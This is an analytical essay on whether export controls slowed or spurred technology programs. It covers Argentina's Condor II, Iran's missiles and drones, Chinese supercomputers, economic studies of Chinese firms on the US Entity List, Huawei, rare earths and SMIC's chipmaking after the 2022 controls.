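Argentina's air force expanded its rocket work after the country lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982. It planned a two-stage missile, the Condor II, to carry about 500 kilograms roughly 1,000 kilometres. It hired a group of European companies for much of the expertise. Egypt joined as a partner, and Iraq supplied money. The governments that founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) had this project in mind.

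The partnership then broke up. West Germany and Italy, where many of the suppliers were based, belonged to the MTCR and came under pressure to stop them. In 1988 American police arrested a rocket engineer in California who was trying to ship missile materials to Egypt, and Egypt withdrew the next year. Carlos Menem became Argentina's president in July 1989, during hyperinflation, and wanted American goodwill and foreign loans. His government announced the end of the project in 1991, over the air force's objections. It later sent the remaining parts of the Condor II, which had never flown, abroad for destruction, and it joined the MTCR in 1993.

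With Iraqi money and European engineers, Argentina might well have tested the missile in the early 1990s. Export controls slowed its development and made it more expensive, but Menem cancelled it because he expected to gain more from the United States than from a missile. South Korea's president had made a similar choice when he gave up his French reprocessing plant. Argentina also had less to fear by then, since it was settling its disputes with Brazil and Chile.

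Brazil kept its rocket program but progressed slowly. American officials feared that Brazil would pay for missiles with profits from launching satellites, and they discouraged other countries from helping. Bhandari writes in *What Does the United States’ MTCR Policy Reform Mean* (2023) that this slowed Brazil's missile development. Brazil's satellite launcher failed on both flights in the 1990s, and in 2003 the third rocket exploded on the ground and killed 21 people. Brazil was also short of money, so the refusals may not have been the main cause of its slow progress.

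### Iran builds missiles instead of an air force

In the 1970s Iran was one of the largest buyers of American weapons, including nearly 80 F-14 fighters. The United States cut off supplies after the 1979 revolution and the seizure of its embassy in Tehran. Iraq invaded the next year and later fired Soviet-made Scud missiles at Iranian cities. Iran was running out of spare parts for its aircraft and had no missiles to fire back.

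Iran bought its first Scuds from Libya in the mid-1980s and about a hundred more from North Korea towards the end of the Iran-Iraq War. North Korea then helped Iran assemble and produce them. In 1998 Iran tested the Shahab-3, which was based on a North Korean missile and could fly about 1,300 kilometres. Chinese and Russian organizations also helped in the 1990s. The Sejjil, a solid-fuelled missile with a range of about 2,000 kilometres, is better evidence of independence because it does not copy any known North Korean design. Iran first flew it in 2008, 29 years after the American cut-off.

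Iran might have acquired missiles even without the cut-off, since the Shah had agreed in 1977 to develop one with Israel. But it would also have had a modern air force and less need for missiles, so the cut-off changed what Iran built as well as when. In June 2025 Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles at Israel but could do little to stop Israeli aircraft from bombing Tehran.

Drones required less help from other governments. Iran began making small reconnaissance drones during its war with Iraq. A simple drone needs a small engine, a satellite navigation receiver and chips that electronics distributors sell worldwide. Russia began using Iranian attack drones against Ukraine in 2022, and investigators who took the wreckage apart found that most of the electronic parts came from American and other foreign companies. One common model had an engine copied from a German design. Iranian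 buyers obtained parts through front companies abroad and did not need the newest chips, which are easier for governments to track.

### A Chinese supercomputer that was already on its way

In June 2013 Tianhe-2, which China's National University of Defense Technology built with Intel processors for a centre in Guangzhou, became the fastest computer in the world. The university planned to raise its speed above 100 petaflops, or 100 million billion calculations a second, with newer Intel chips. The US Commerce Department told Intel in August 2014 that it needed a licence to sell them, and then refused one. In February 2015 the department put the university and three supercomputer centres on its Entity List of foreign organizations that may receive controlled American goods only under licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) justified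 the listing on the grounds that the university's machines were believed to be used for work on nuclear explosives.

The refusal became widely known in April 2015, when Intel confirmed it to the press. The Register's *US govt bans Intel from selling chips to China's supercomputer boffins* (2015) predicted that the refusal would backfire by encouraging the Chinese government to spend more on its own processors. In June 2016, Sunway TaihuLight, a machine at Wuxi with Chinese-designed processors, took first place in the world ranking with 93 petaflops, almost three times the speed of Tianhe-2.

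The refusal cannot have produced TaihuLight, because the processor was already too far along in development. Its designers had announced the ShenWei line in 2006, and this processor belonged to the fourth generation, according to WikiChip's *SunWay*. The third generation was running a smaller supercomputer in Jinan in 2011. *The Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer* (Fu, Liao and colleagues, 2016) reports that software work for the new machine began on a pilot system about a year before the paper was written, around the time the refusal became public. Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, also concludes that the embargo probably did not change the timetable. The United States did not list the Wuxi centre in 2015 and added it only in 2021.

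The refusal did set Tianhe-2 back. The university replaced Intel's accelerators, the chips that did most of the calculating, with its own Matrix-2000, but kept Intel's main processors. According to WikiChip, the Matrix-2000 was already being planned before the ban. HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator, Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017) reported that the upgrade was about a quarter complete in September 2017. In June 2018 the improved machine ranked fourth in the world. Feldman thought Tianhe-2 would have reached 100 petaflops well before TaihuLight if Intel had supplied the new chips. That is probably too early, since Intel put them on general sale only in June 2016, the month of TaihuLight's debut. It seems more likely that the refusal delayed the upgrade by one to two years.

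### What TaihuLight could not do well

The world ranking uses a test called Linpack, which solves a large set of equations and rewards fast calculation much more than fast memory. TaihuLight had slow memory of an older type. Dongarra, one of the ranking's organizers, calculates in his slides *International HPC Activities* that TaihuLight's processor could perform about 22 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte of data, compared with about seven for Intel's newest accelerator. In programs that need data constantly, the processor spent most of its time waiting for it.

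Another test, HPCG, imitates such programs. Its June 2016 results put TaihuLight third, at 0.3 percent of its theoretical speed, behind Tianhe-2 and Japan's K computer (HPCG 2016). The K computer was about a ninth as fast as TaihuLight on Linpack but had slightly more memory.

Writing software was also difficult. Each processor had 256 simple computing cores and four more capible cores that managed them. An ordinary program ran badly because it used only the managing cores. Scientists had to rewrite their programs to use the others, and Dongarra reports that ten people working on an atmospheric model expanded its code from 20,000 lines to 100,000. This work succeeded for some problems. Three of the six finalists for that year's Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in scientific computing, used TaihuLight, and one of them won.

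The refusal seems to have had more effect on the machines that came next. Dongarra described the Chinese attitude afterwards as "Anything but from the US", and said the government planned to build a machine about ten times as fast as TaihuLight with no American chips. But the defence university went on buying American parts under another name, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019).

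### Why the results differed

China had the strongest starting base, with three earlier generations of processors and a working supercomputer. India had a small engine and some incomplete documents. Iran started with almost no missile industry, but it got complete missiles that it could take apart and North Koreans to teach it. Argentina hired foreigners for much of the difficult work, so it could not easily continue after they left.

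Access to other suppliers did not always speed up indigenization. North Korea taught Iran to make missiles, but Russia sold India finished stages and refused to explain the technology. These sales let India keep flying the GSLV and gave Russia a reason to keep withholding its knowledge. Argentina's main European suppliers were from MTCR countries, and it found no replacements, which fits Goswami's conditions for effective denial.

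A small market hurt India more than a shortage of money did. The GSLV flew only eight times between 2001 and 2014, so the engine's makers had few chances to learn by repetition. Iran, by contrast, could practise on large numbers of missiles and drones. China's TaihuLight supercomputer used 40,960 ShenWei processors, but nearly all potential customers outside Chinese state laboratories could buy Intel chips, which had far more software. In 2016 Intel supplied the processors for 91 percent of the world's 500 fastest computers.

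Political will mattered most to whether a program continued. Iran's leaders had seen missiles hit their cities and had little American aid left to lose, while Menem had much to gain by giving up the Condor. India's government supported its engine through twenty years of failures, but political support could not give the engineers the knowledge of why a Russian pump had a particular shape.

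## Chinese firms under American export bans, 2007 to 2022

Historians have to rely on old schedules and people's recollections to judge how much being refused an engine or supercomputer harmed a country. American export controls on China have affected so many companies that economists can compare them with similar companies that were not affected. Some studies find that the controls made Chinese firms more inventive, while others find that they made firms less inventive or much smaller. The results differ mostly because the studies compared and counted different things.

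### The 2007 rule on goods with military uses

In June 2007 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence for certain exports to China if the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer would put them to military use. The rule mostly covered electronics and machinery that had not needed a licence before. American companies often could not tell which Chinese customers had ties to the army, so many stopped selling to any who might put them in breach of the rule. The department offered to approve trustworthy buyers in advance, but few Chinese firms could meet its conditions.

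The best study of the rule's effects, by Liu and colleagues, uses a late change to the list. A July 2006 draft covered 77 product groups, but officials dropped 18 after public comments, which left 59 under control. The study compares Chinese manufacturers that had imported any of the 59 before 2007 with those that had imported at least one of the 18 but none of the 59. It covers about 10,000 firms between 2000 and 2013 and uses difference-in-differences, the method Juhász used for French cotton.

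The value of controlled goods that affected firms bought from the United States fell by 89.5 percent. Their purchases of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, because they did not buy more elsewhere. Compared with the other importers, their spending on research and development (R&D) rose by 49.1 percent, their patent applications by 41.3 percent and their number of active inventors by 30.4 percent. Most of the extra patents were unrelated to the controlled goods, so the firms were doing more than designing replacements.

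Chinese companies that supplied the same kinds of goods responded more narrowly. Their patent applications related to the controlled products rose by 361 percent, while their other applications hardly changed. The percentage is high because they had previously applied for almost no such patents. The increase was about seven applications a year for every hundred suppliers.

The result for suppliers is also the least secure. The tax invoices that show who sold to whom begin only in 2014, so the study had to assume that firms had the same suppliers before 2007. It therefore counts a company that started making a controlled product because of the rule, and was still selling it in 2014, as a supplier from the beginning, but leaves out any that tried and gave up before 2014. This probably makes the suppliers look more successful than they were.

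The findings on importers are stronger, though they depend somewhat on the method. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a very similar unaffected one, patents still rose clearly, but the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. Another method, which needed complete records for every firm, shrank the sample and made several other results uncertain. Granted patents rose as well as applications, so it is less likely that firms were just filing copies of foreign inventions, which Chinese examiners are supposed to reject.

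A harder problem is that officials chose the 18 dropped products by considering how useful each was to the military, how much of it American companies exported, and whether China could buy it elsewhere. The products that stayed on the list were therefore probably more important to China's armed forces and harder to replace. In 2006 the Chinese government had also adopted a 15-year science plan that called for less dependence on foreign technology, and the plan may have favoured research in the same fields. Affected and unaffected firms had followed similar paths before 2007, which supports comparing them, but the plan would have begun to take effect at about the same time as the American rule.

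The affected firms' sales fell by 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent relative to the other importers, so the rule did not make them better off, even if it caused the whole increase in patents. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research led to lasting gains in technology or productivity.

### What happens to companies on the Entity List

The 2007 rule restricted particular products, whereas the Entity List restricts almost all American exports to particular organizations, usually with a presumption that officials will deny a licence. The United States never added more than 25 Chinese organizations to the list in a year before 2018, but has added about 140 a year on average since then.

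In *Technological Decoupling*, a World Bank study, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) identified 182 listed Chinese firms in a worldwide patent database. They compared those listed between 2013 and 2019 with unlisted firms in the same industries that had similar patent records. Listing reduced a firm's patent applications by 9.9 percent, or by 14.0 percent when the applications were adjusted for quality, based on how often later patents cited them.

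The entire decline in patenting came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Other listed firms patented at least as much as before. After listing, the firms with American ties had fewer American co-inventors. Huawei, for example, cut more than 600 jobs at its American research company two months after the Commerce Department listed it. These firms also worked less with inventors from Japan, South Korea and other rich Asian economies, but more with Europeans. Firms with the largest patent collections in their industries suffered less, which fits the nuclear and rocket cases, where the starting base was also important.

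The Entity List may not fully explain the lost partnerships. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that made many American researchers wary of Chinese colleagues. Cao and colleagues controlled for events that affected a whole industry in a given year, but the campaign may have made American inventors especially nervous about working with blacklisted firms.

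That study found a modest fall in patents, but *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) found a much larger fall in sales. The three economists work at MITRE, a non-profit organization that does research for the US government. Using company accounts from 2012 to 2024, they estimate that listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent, compared with similar unlisted firms. The estimated loss of revenue grew from 35 percent after one year to 82 percent after five.

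Albertson and colleagues suggest that the ban on buying parts reduced sales so much because listed firms had to make worse products or could not fill their orders, and because some customers avoided them as risky. The firms mostly kept their factories and equipment, and they cut staff more slowly than their sales fell. They paid for this partly by drawing down their cash. Retaining so many employees was expensive, but some of them might later develop replacements for the banned parts.

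These estimates come from a small and unusual sample. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese organizations on the list had published enough accounts, including at least three years of figures after listing. Companies that closed soon after listing are missing, so the finding that listed firms generally stayed solvent is not very informative. The five-year figures come only from firms listed before 2020. The average firm had about 640 employees and annual revenue of 700 million yuan before listing, so the results describe medium-sized companies much better than giants such as Huawei.

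### More research, or smaller companies doing the same research

Several studies find that listing made firms more innovative. *Export controls and innovation performance* (Anwar, Hu and colleagues, 2024) finds the clearest increase among firms that relied heavily on American imports and firms that sold only in China. Unlisted Chinese firms in the same industries also became more innovative, while the American suppliers became less so.

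Part of the apparent increase may arise because economists often measure research spending as a share of a company's assets. This ratio, called R&D intensity, rises when a firm spends more on research, but also when it spends the same amount and shrinks. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, examined spending and assets separately for manufacturing and information technology companies traded on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges. In the year of listing, total assets fell by about 6 percent and R&D spending did not change significantly. They also describe a study by Hu and colleagues in which listed firms' R&D intensity rose but their patents hardly changed, as one would expect if the firms had simply shrunk.

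The Chinese government used subsidies to soften the effect of the bans. Hayakawa and Yang find that subsidies to listed firms rose by about 23 percent in the year of listing. The increase went mainly to firms whose suppliers were almost certain to be refused a licence. Firms whose suppliers could still hope for one built up stocks instead, probably because they feared that the rules would tighten.

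Subsidies may help explain why Hayakawa and Yang find so much less damage than the MITRE economists. Hayakawa and Yang also looked mainly at the first year, before most of the damage had appeared, and counted every traded company in a listed corporate group as listed. Some of those companies could still legally buy American goods, which would make the average effect look smaller. Even the 6 percent fall in assets disappeared when Hayakawa and Yang used a different method.

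### Who got the business

Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling*, traced the supply relationships of companies on three American export-control lists, including the Entity List. The Chinese companies dropped American suppliers and took on roughly as many Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. The infant-industry argument predicts this, because losing American suppliers leaves a company open to buying from others, but the number of suppliers doesn't show whether the new parts were as good as the old ones.

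American companies' share prices fell by an average of 2.5 percent in the 20 trading days after a Chinese customer was added to an American export control list, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value. Their revenue later fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 7.1 percent, compared with similar exporters. They also stopped supplying some Chinese customers that were not on any list, apparently because they feared that the goods would be passed on to listed companies. The controls therefore gave Chinese suppliers a larger market than the American government had intended.

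Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern in patents. Firms in fields that supplied technology to the sanctioned fields patented modestly more, whereas firms that used the sanctioned fields' technology patented less. For example, a ban on chip designers could encourage inventions in chipmaking materials while holding back companies that need the chips. Data from the materials companies alone would make the ban look as if it had helped China.

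Suppliers in other countries can also benefit. *Throwing sand in the chips*, a European Commission working paper by Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), uses monthly trade figures up to August 2024 to study four rounds of American chip controls between 2020 and 2023. The controls reduced American chip exports to China by about 21 percent, though the estimate is fairly uncertain. Meanwhile, the other main producers' sales of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66.2 percent, or more than $11 billion a year. Japan's sales rose by 65 percent, and the European Union's more than doubled.

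Chinese buyers may have rushed because they expected the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own exports, which both did in 2023. Some of the extra machines were probably early purchases rather than additional ones. Bonnet and colleagues find no lasting fall in China's share of world chip production, but Chinese factories planned years earlier were opening at the time. Their production figures also combine advanced and ordinary chips, and the controls were meant to stop only advanced ones.

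After the 2007 rule, Chinese importers did not get more of the controlled goods from other countries, possibly because officials reviewing the draft list had considered whether China could buy each product elsewhere. For chipmaking equipment, however, China had good alternatives until the allied governments joined the ban. This supports Goswami's point that denial works best when the countries that control the supply chain act together.

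### Why the studies reach different answers

A manufacturer that loses one imported component still has its customers, its foreign partners and most of its suppliers, and it can afford to hire engineers to work on the problem. A company on an American export blacklist may lose American software, parts, co-inventors and some of its customers all at once. This difference is probably the main reason patents rose after the 2007 rule but fell in the World Bank study, and sales fell by a few percent in one case but by more than half in the MITRE study.

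The two patent studies also counted different patents and sampled different firms. Liu and colleagues used applications to the Chinese patent office and included utility models, a cheaper kind of patent for small improvements, which China grants without a full examination. Cao and colleagues left utility models out and used a worldwide database. They also excluded firms with fewer than three years of patenting, whereas most of the importers in the study of the 2007 rule applied for no patents in a typical year. A ban can more easily push such a firm to file its first patent than make an experienced research company more inventive.

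The timing of the restrictions also makes their effects harder to isolate. The 2007 rule came when Chinese industry was growing very fast and local governments were paying companies to apply for patents. Most listings in the later studies came after 2018, when tariffs and political tension were affecting listed and unlisted firms alike. Comparing the two groups leaves out any effect they shared. If the threat of future bans made every Chinese technology company do more research, none of these studies would detect it.

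### What patents leave out

A patent shows that somebody described an idea and thought it worth a fee, but not that a factory can make the product cheaply and reliably, which is often harder, as it was for India's cryogenic engine. Companies also keep many manufacturing methods secret instead of patenting them, and firms that work for the military have particular reason to do so. A sanctioned company may therefore be learning a great deal that never appears in its patents.

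A firm's patent count can also fall without the firm becoming less inventive. Cao and colleagues point out that a firm that has lost its foreign customers has less reason to pay for patent protection abroad. They count each invention once, wherever the firm first filed it, which limits this problem for the total. But the fall in international applications may be due as much to lost markets as to a decline in inventiveness.

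No study has compiled, for a large number of restricted products, when Chinese firms first made each one, how well it worked and how many they sold. The outline of this history is well known for one company, however.

### Huawei loses its phones and returns

Huawei was the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment when the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in May 2019, accusing it of breaking American sanctions on Iran. It was also one of the two largest phone makers and sold about 240 million phones that year. It designed its own processors, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the best of them, and the phones ran Google's Android.

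The listing stopped Google from supplying its apps and services for new Huawei phones. This had little effect on Chinese customers, because Google's services had long been unavailable in China, but phones without them were hard to sell in Europe. Huawei offset much of the loss with sales in China, and in the second quarter of 2020, a year after the listing, it briefly became the world's largest phone maker.

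A second American measure did far more damage. In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended its rules to foreign factories that used American equipment to make Huawei's chips, and in September TSMC stopped deliveries. Revenue from Huawei's consumer business, mostly phones, fell from about 483 billion yuan in 2020 to 243 billion in 2021. By 2022 the company was selling only about 30 million phones a year. The United States allowed the American company Qualcomm to sell it processors, but only for the older 4G networks.

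Part of the fall came from Huawei's sale of Honor, its cheaper phone brand, to a group of Chinese buyers in November 2020. Honor was not on the Entity List, so under its new owners it could buy from Qualcomm and Google again. Other Chinese phone makers also took over some of Huawei's customers. China's phone industry therefore lost much less than Huawei did. A study that compares listed with unlisted firms counts such a shift twice, because the shift lowers the listed firm's sales and raises those of its unlisted competitors.

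Huawei started work on its own operating system before the ban cut it off from Google, though the ban gave the project its importance. Cao and colleagues say that the loss of Google led Huawei to develop the system, but in March 2019, two months before the listing, the head of its phone business told a German newspaper that the company had already prepared one in case it lost Android. Huawei announced HarmonyOS that August and put it on phones in 2021. The early phone versions still used Android's freely available code, so they could run Android apps. A version without that code reached customers only in 2024, so full independence took about five years, even with a head start and free software.

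Huawei's research budget shows why R&D intensity, or research spending as a share of revenue, can mislead. Huawei's research spending grew more slowly after the ban than before it. According to the figures in Hayakawa and Yang, it rose from 59.6 billion yuan in 2015 to 101.5 billion in 2018, or about 19 percent a year, and then to 161.5 billion in 2022, or about 12 percent a year. But its share of revenue rose from about 14 percent in 2018 to 25 percent in 2022, which looks like an acceleration. Most of that increase came from higher spending, but the share would have risen less if revenue had also grown. Instead, revenue was about 11 percent lower in 2022 than in 2018.

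In August 2023, less than three years after its last delivery from TSMC, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a processor that Huawei had designed and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had manufactured. The processor performed about as well as the one TSMC had made for Huawei in 2020, but the phone Apple released the following month had a chip from a manufacturing process two generations ahead. Commerce Secretary Raimondo later played down the Huawei chip, and Liu and colleagues quote her as saying that Chinese technology was "years behind what we have in the United States".

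She was right about the chip's quality, but the ban had probably also led SMIC to make a leading phone processor sooner. Without the ban, Huawei, SMIC's most demanding Chinese customer, would have kept ordering its best processors from TSMC, and SMIC would have had little chance of making one so soon. Huawei would also have had a much faster phone in 2023. The ban set its phones back by about three years and took away most of its foreign phone business. Its consumer revenue in 2023 was still only about half what it had been in 2020.

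### When China was the supplier

Firms outside China have also responded to being refused supplies with new research. In 2010 China, then almost the only supplier of rare earths, restricted their export. Manufacturers use small amounts of these metals in magnets, lamps and catalysts. Cao Jun reports in *Making rare earths rarer* that China cut its export quota by 40 percent that year and reduced the first quota for 2011 by another 35 percent. The shortage became a political matter in September 2010, when China and Japan quarrelled over a group of islands.

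Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025) studied the effects on customers in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*. Rare earth prices outside China rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level and stayed high for about five years. Companies such as Toyota, Tesla and Hitachi soon announced work on products that needed less of the metals or none. Patents for using rare earths more efficiently surged outside China, growing faster than other patents in the same industries.

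More surprisingly, exports outside China grew faster in the industries that depended most on rare earths. Alfaro and colleagues compared industries within each country before and after 2010. They found that an industry whose dependence was one standard deviation above average increased its exports by an extra 0.35 percentage points a year until 2018. Similar industries in China, which still had plenty of the metals, showed no such gain. In the economists' model of world trade, foreign countries would have suffered considerable losses if their technology had stayed the same, but new technology removed almost all of them.

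This is better evidence than the patent counts alone, because exports show that customers bought the resulting products. But the foreign manufacturers had an easier task than a Chinese chipmaker. They were already among the most advanced in the world and could still buy some rare earths at a high price. They also only had to use less of a material, while a firm that loses access to an advanced machine has to build a new one or do without.

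The foreign companies did not become independent of China either. China dropped its rare-earth quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization, and by then prices had collapsed. Users had learned to use less of the metals, but once cheap Chinese supplies returned, few had a reason to pay for another source. Molycorp, which had reopened a large American mine during the shortage, went bankrupt that June. Lynas, an Australian producer, survived with the help of Japanese state-backed loans. China still does about 60 percent of the world's rare-earth mining and 90 percent of the processing, and in April 2025 it restricted exports again in response to American tariffs.

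### A rise that began before the controls

China was becoming more self-reliant in science long before the United States started adding large numbers of Chinese companies to its export-control lists. In *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, Chen and Esposito (2026) searched 6.4 million Chinese patents for scientific phrases, such as the name of a material or a chemical process, and then looked for earlier scientific papers that contained the same phrases. Chinese papers accounted for 1 percent of the matches in 2000 and 26 percent in 2025. The American share fell from 32 to 17 percent over the same period, and China overtook the United States in 2021.

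This change partly reflects the large increase in Chinese papers. A shared phrase also does not prove that an inventor learned from a particular paper, so Chen and Esposito checked where each phrase first appeared. Among ideas less than ten years old, the share that originated in China rose from 7 to 46 percent. Among older ideas, it was only 3 percent in 2025, compared with 41 percent for the United States. Chinese inventors thus rely on a large stock of American discoveries, but export controls cannot withdraw these because they have been public for years.

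Chinese patents increased greatly after 2018 as part of a long rise, and most of that increase would probably have happened without any export controls. It is therefore easy to give the controls too much credit for Chinese progress.

Chen and Esposito conclude that restricting China's access to American science is becoming less effective. That seems right for published research, but it does not follow that restrictions on equipment are becoming less effective too. Chinese semiconductor patents already have more in common with Chinese papers than with American papers, yet China's chip factories still depend heavily on foreign machines.

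## China's chip factories after the October 2022 controls

The Chinese government worried about the country's dependence on foreign chipmaking machines long before the American controls of October 2022. Its 2006 science plan called for self-sufficiency in chips. In 2014 it created an investment fund for the industry, usually known as the Big Fund, and in 2015 it launched Made in China 2025, a program to replace foreign technology in many industries.

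A roadmap for the program set targets for Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment. They were supposed to supply half of the country's equipment for 90- to 32-nanometre chips before 2020, and 30 percent of its equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre chips before 2025. The nanometre figures are labels for generations of the manufacturing process, and a smaller number means that more transistors fit in the same area. Chinese companies were also supposed to make immersion DUV machines, which print finer patterns by shining light through a layer of water, before 2025, and EUV machines before 2030.

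Gregory Allen of the Washington think tank CSIS uses these targets in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* to argue that China was seeking independence regardless of American policy. The state also spent heavily on this effort. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an investigation by the House Select Committee on the CCP, puts the Big Fund's first two rounds, in 2014 and 2019, at $52 billion and the third at $48 billion or more. Naura, one of China's leading toolmakers, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021 alone.

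Allen thinks no change in American policy would make China give up this goal. He says that if the United States offered to sell China nuclear submarines, China would buy them, copy them and keep funding its own shipyards. He also notes that Chinese companies came to dominate solar cells, and became formidable in electric cars, without an American export ban to spur them.

This argument is convincing about the government, but less so about the factories that have to use the machines. An unreliable machine can ruin many wafers, so few factory managers wanted to try Chinese ones. They began to change their minds out of fear after April 2018, when the United States cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from American chips. According to Allen, the memory maker YMTC began replacing its American equipment in 2019, with more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers working on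 it full-time. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time. Without the threat of controls, Chinese toolmakers would probably have had plenty of money but reluctant customers.

### What the United States and its allies refused

In 2019 the United States persuaded the Dutch government not to let ASML ship an EUV machine to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. No EUV machine has gone to China since, according to *In the Chip War, Export Bans Have Worked* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026). In December 2020 the Commerce Department put SMIC on the Entity List, but it refused licences only for equipment needed specifically for chips of 10 nanometres and below, and continued to license other sales.

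The October 2022 rules covered the whole country. They restricted machines useful only for advanced production, which for processors means 16 or 14 nanometres and below. They also barred Americans from supporting advanced Chinese factories without a licence, so American engineers could no longer service the machines there.

Japan and the Netherlands reached an informal agreement with the United States in January 2023. That July, Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The Netherlands restricted ASML's best immersion DUV machines later that year and tightened its rules on older models in September 2024. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, said in a 2026 report that the gap between the American and Dutch measures gave Chinese companies two years to stock up.

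In December 2024 the United States added more types of equipment, software that helps older machines print finer patterns, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its export controls. The HBM rule also applies to foreign factories that use American technology, including those of the largest producers, SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, written in mid-2026, finds no substantial update to the controls on chips and equipment since December 2024.

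### Printing fine lines with coarse light

DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, compared with 13.5 for EUV. In a single exposure, an immersion DUV machine can't print lines much closer together than 80 nanometres, measured from centre to centre. SMIC's newest process needs some lines to be 32 nanometres apart.

One solution is to split the pattern into two or more sets of widely spaced lines and print each set in its own exposure, shifted so that its lines fall between the others. For the tightest lines SMIC uses a more elaborate method. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, reconstructed it by cutting open a Huawei phone processor and measuring its transistors:

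1. The DUV machine prints temporary ridges 128 nanometres apart.
2. Other machines coat the ridges with a thin film and etch it off the flat surfaces, which leaves a thin wall on each side of every ridge.
3. The factory removes the ridges. Twice as many walls remain, 64 nanometres apart.
4. The factory repeats the coating and etching, with the walls serving as ridges, and gets new walls 32 nanometres apart.
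5. Etching machines transfer the pattern into the silicon, and further exposures mark the places where the lines need cutting.

TSMC had already taken this approach in 2018, using only DUV machines for its first 7-nanometre process before turning to EUV. SMIC was shipping 7-nanometre chips by the middle of 2022, a few months before the October controls, so the controls cannot have prompted it to develop the process.

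### Why the chips cost more

A 7-nanometre chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and DUV machines have to expose each of the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times. The institute estimates that Chinese factories need one and a half to two times as many hours on these machines per wafer as TSMC does with EUV. They also need more coating and etching.

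Every extra step can introduce a speck of dust or a slight misalignment. If a factory added 40 steps and each ruined 1 percent of the chips, it would lose about a third of its output.

SMIC does not publish its yields, and outside estimates are poor. The American Enterprise Institute repeats a claim that SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent. The claim comes from March 2025 trade press, before SMIC's newest process had appeared in any phone, so it is weak evidence about yields in 2026.

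Defects ruin a larger share of large chips than of small ones. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights judges SMIC's newest process good enough for a phone processor but expects low yields for the much larger chips used in data centres. The Huawei phone processor measures about 140 square millimetres. If 70 percent of such chips worked and defects fell at random, only about 17 percent of chips five times as large would be free of defects. The real loss may be smaller, because designers can switch off a faulty part of a large chip and sell the rest.

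### Stuck near 7 nanometres

SMIC's newest process, N+3, went into Huawei's phones in late 2025. Notebookcheck reports that it fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 108 million for TSMC's N6. Reaching this density without EUV, which TSMC uses for several layers of N6, is a considerable achievement, but TSMC introduced N6 in 2020. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) classes N+3 as an improved 7-nanometre process and finds it well short of a 5-nanometre process.

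The chips are also less efficient than their density suggests. Ahmad and Wagner found that one of Apple's low-power processor cores did 20 percent more work than the fastest core in Huawei's chip while using 1 watt, compared with 4.5 watts for the Huawei core. They attributed part of the difference to Huawei's design. Overall, the chip performed about as well as those in leading Android phones from three years earlier.

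SMIC's earlier progress gives a rough baseline. It began making 14-nanometre chips in 2019 and was selling 7-nanometre chips by 2022, each about four years after TSMC reached a similar generation. TSMC began making 5-nanometre chips in 2020, so with the same lag SMIC would have followed in 2024. N+3 was still China's most advanced process in June 2026, which suggests a delay of at least two years so far. SMIC might have slowed down anyway, since each generation is harder than the last. Intel, which faced no export controls, was years late with its 10-nanometre process.

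SMIC also cannot make enough advanced chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China's capacity for advanced processors had grown only slightly since 2020. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, July 2026) described this shortage as a more immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia than chip design.

SMIC's record revenue is a poor guide to its progress in advanced chips. Its factories ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, says the American controls have given it a captive market. In the third quarter its revenue rose to a record $3.19 billion, with 90.8 percent coming from China, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*, an article in the state-run Global Times. SMIC's co-chief executive credited the strong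 quarter to products such as power-control chips and specialty memory, which AI data centres need but don't require the finest processes to make.

### Chinese toolmakers win customers

The clearest evidence that the controls sped up any part of China's chip program comes from the companies that sell machines to its factories. In CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell say Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the controls. They put the share at 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025, and at 40 percent for machines that etch wafers or coat them with thin films. They think most of these sales were for making older chips. For example, Naura reportedly supplies 60 percent of one type of furnace on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines.

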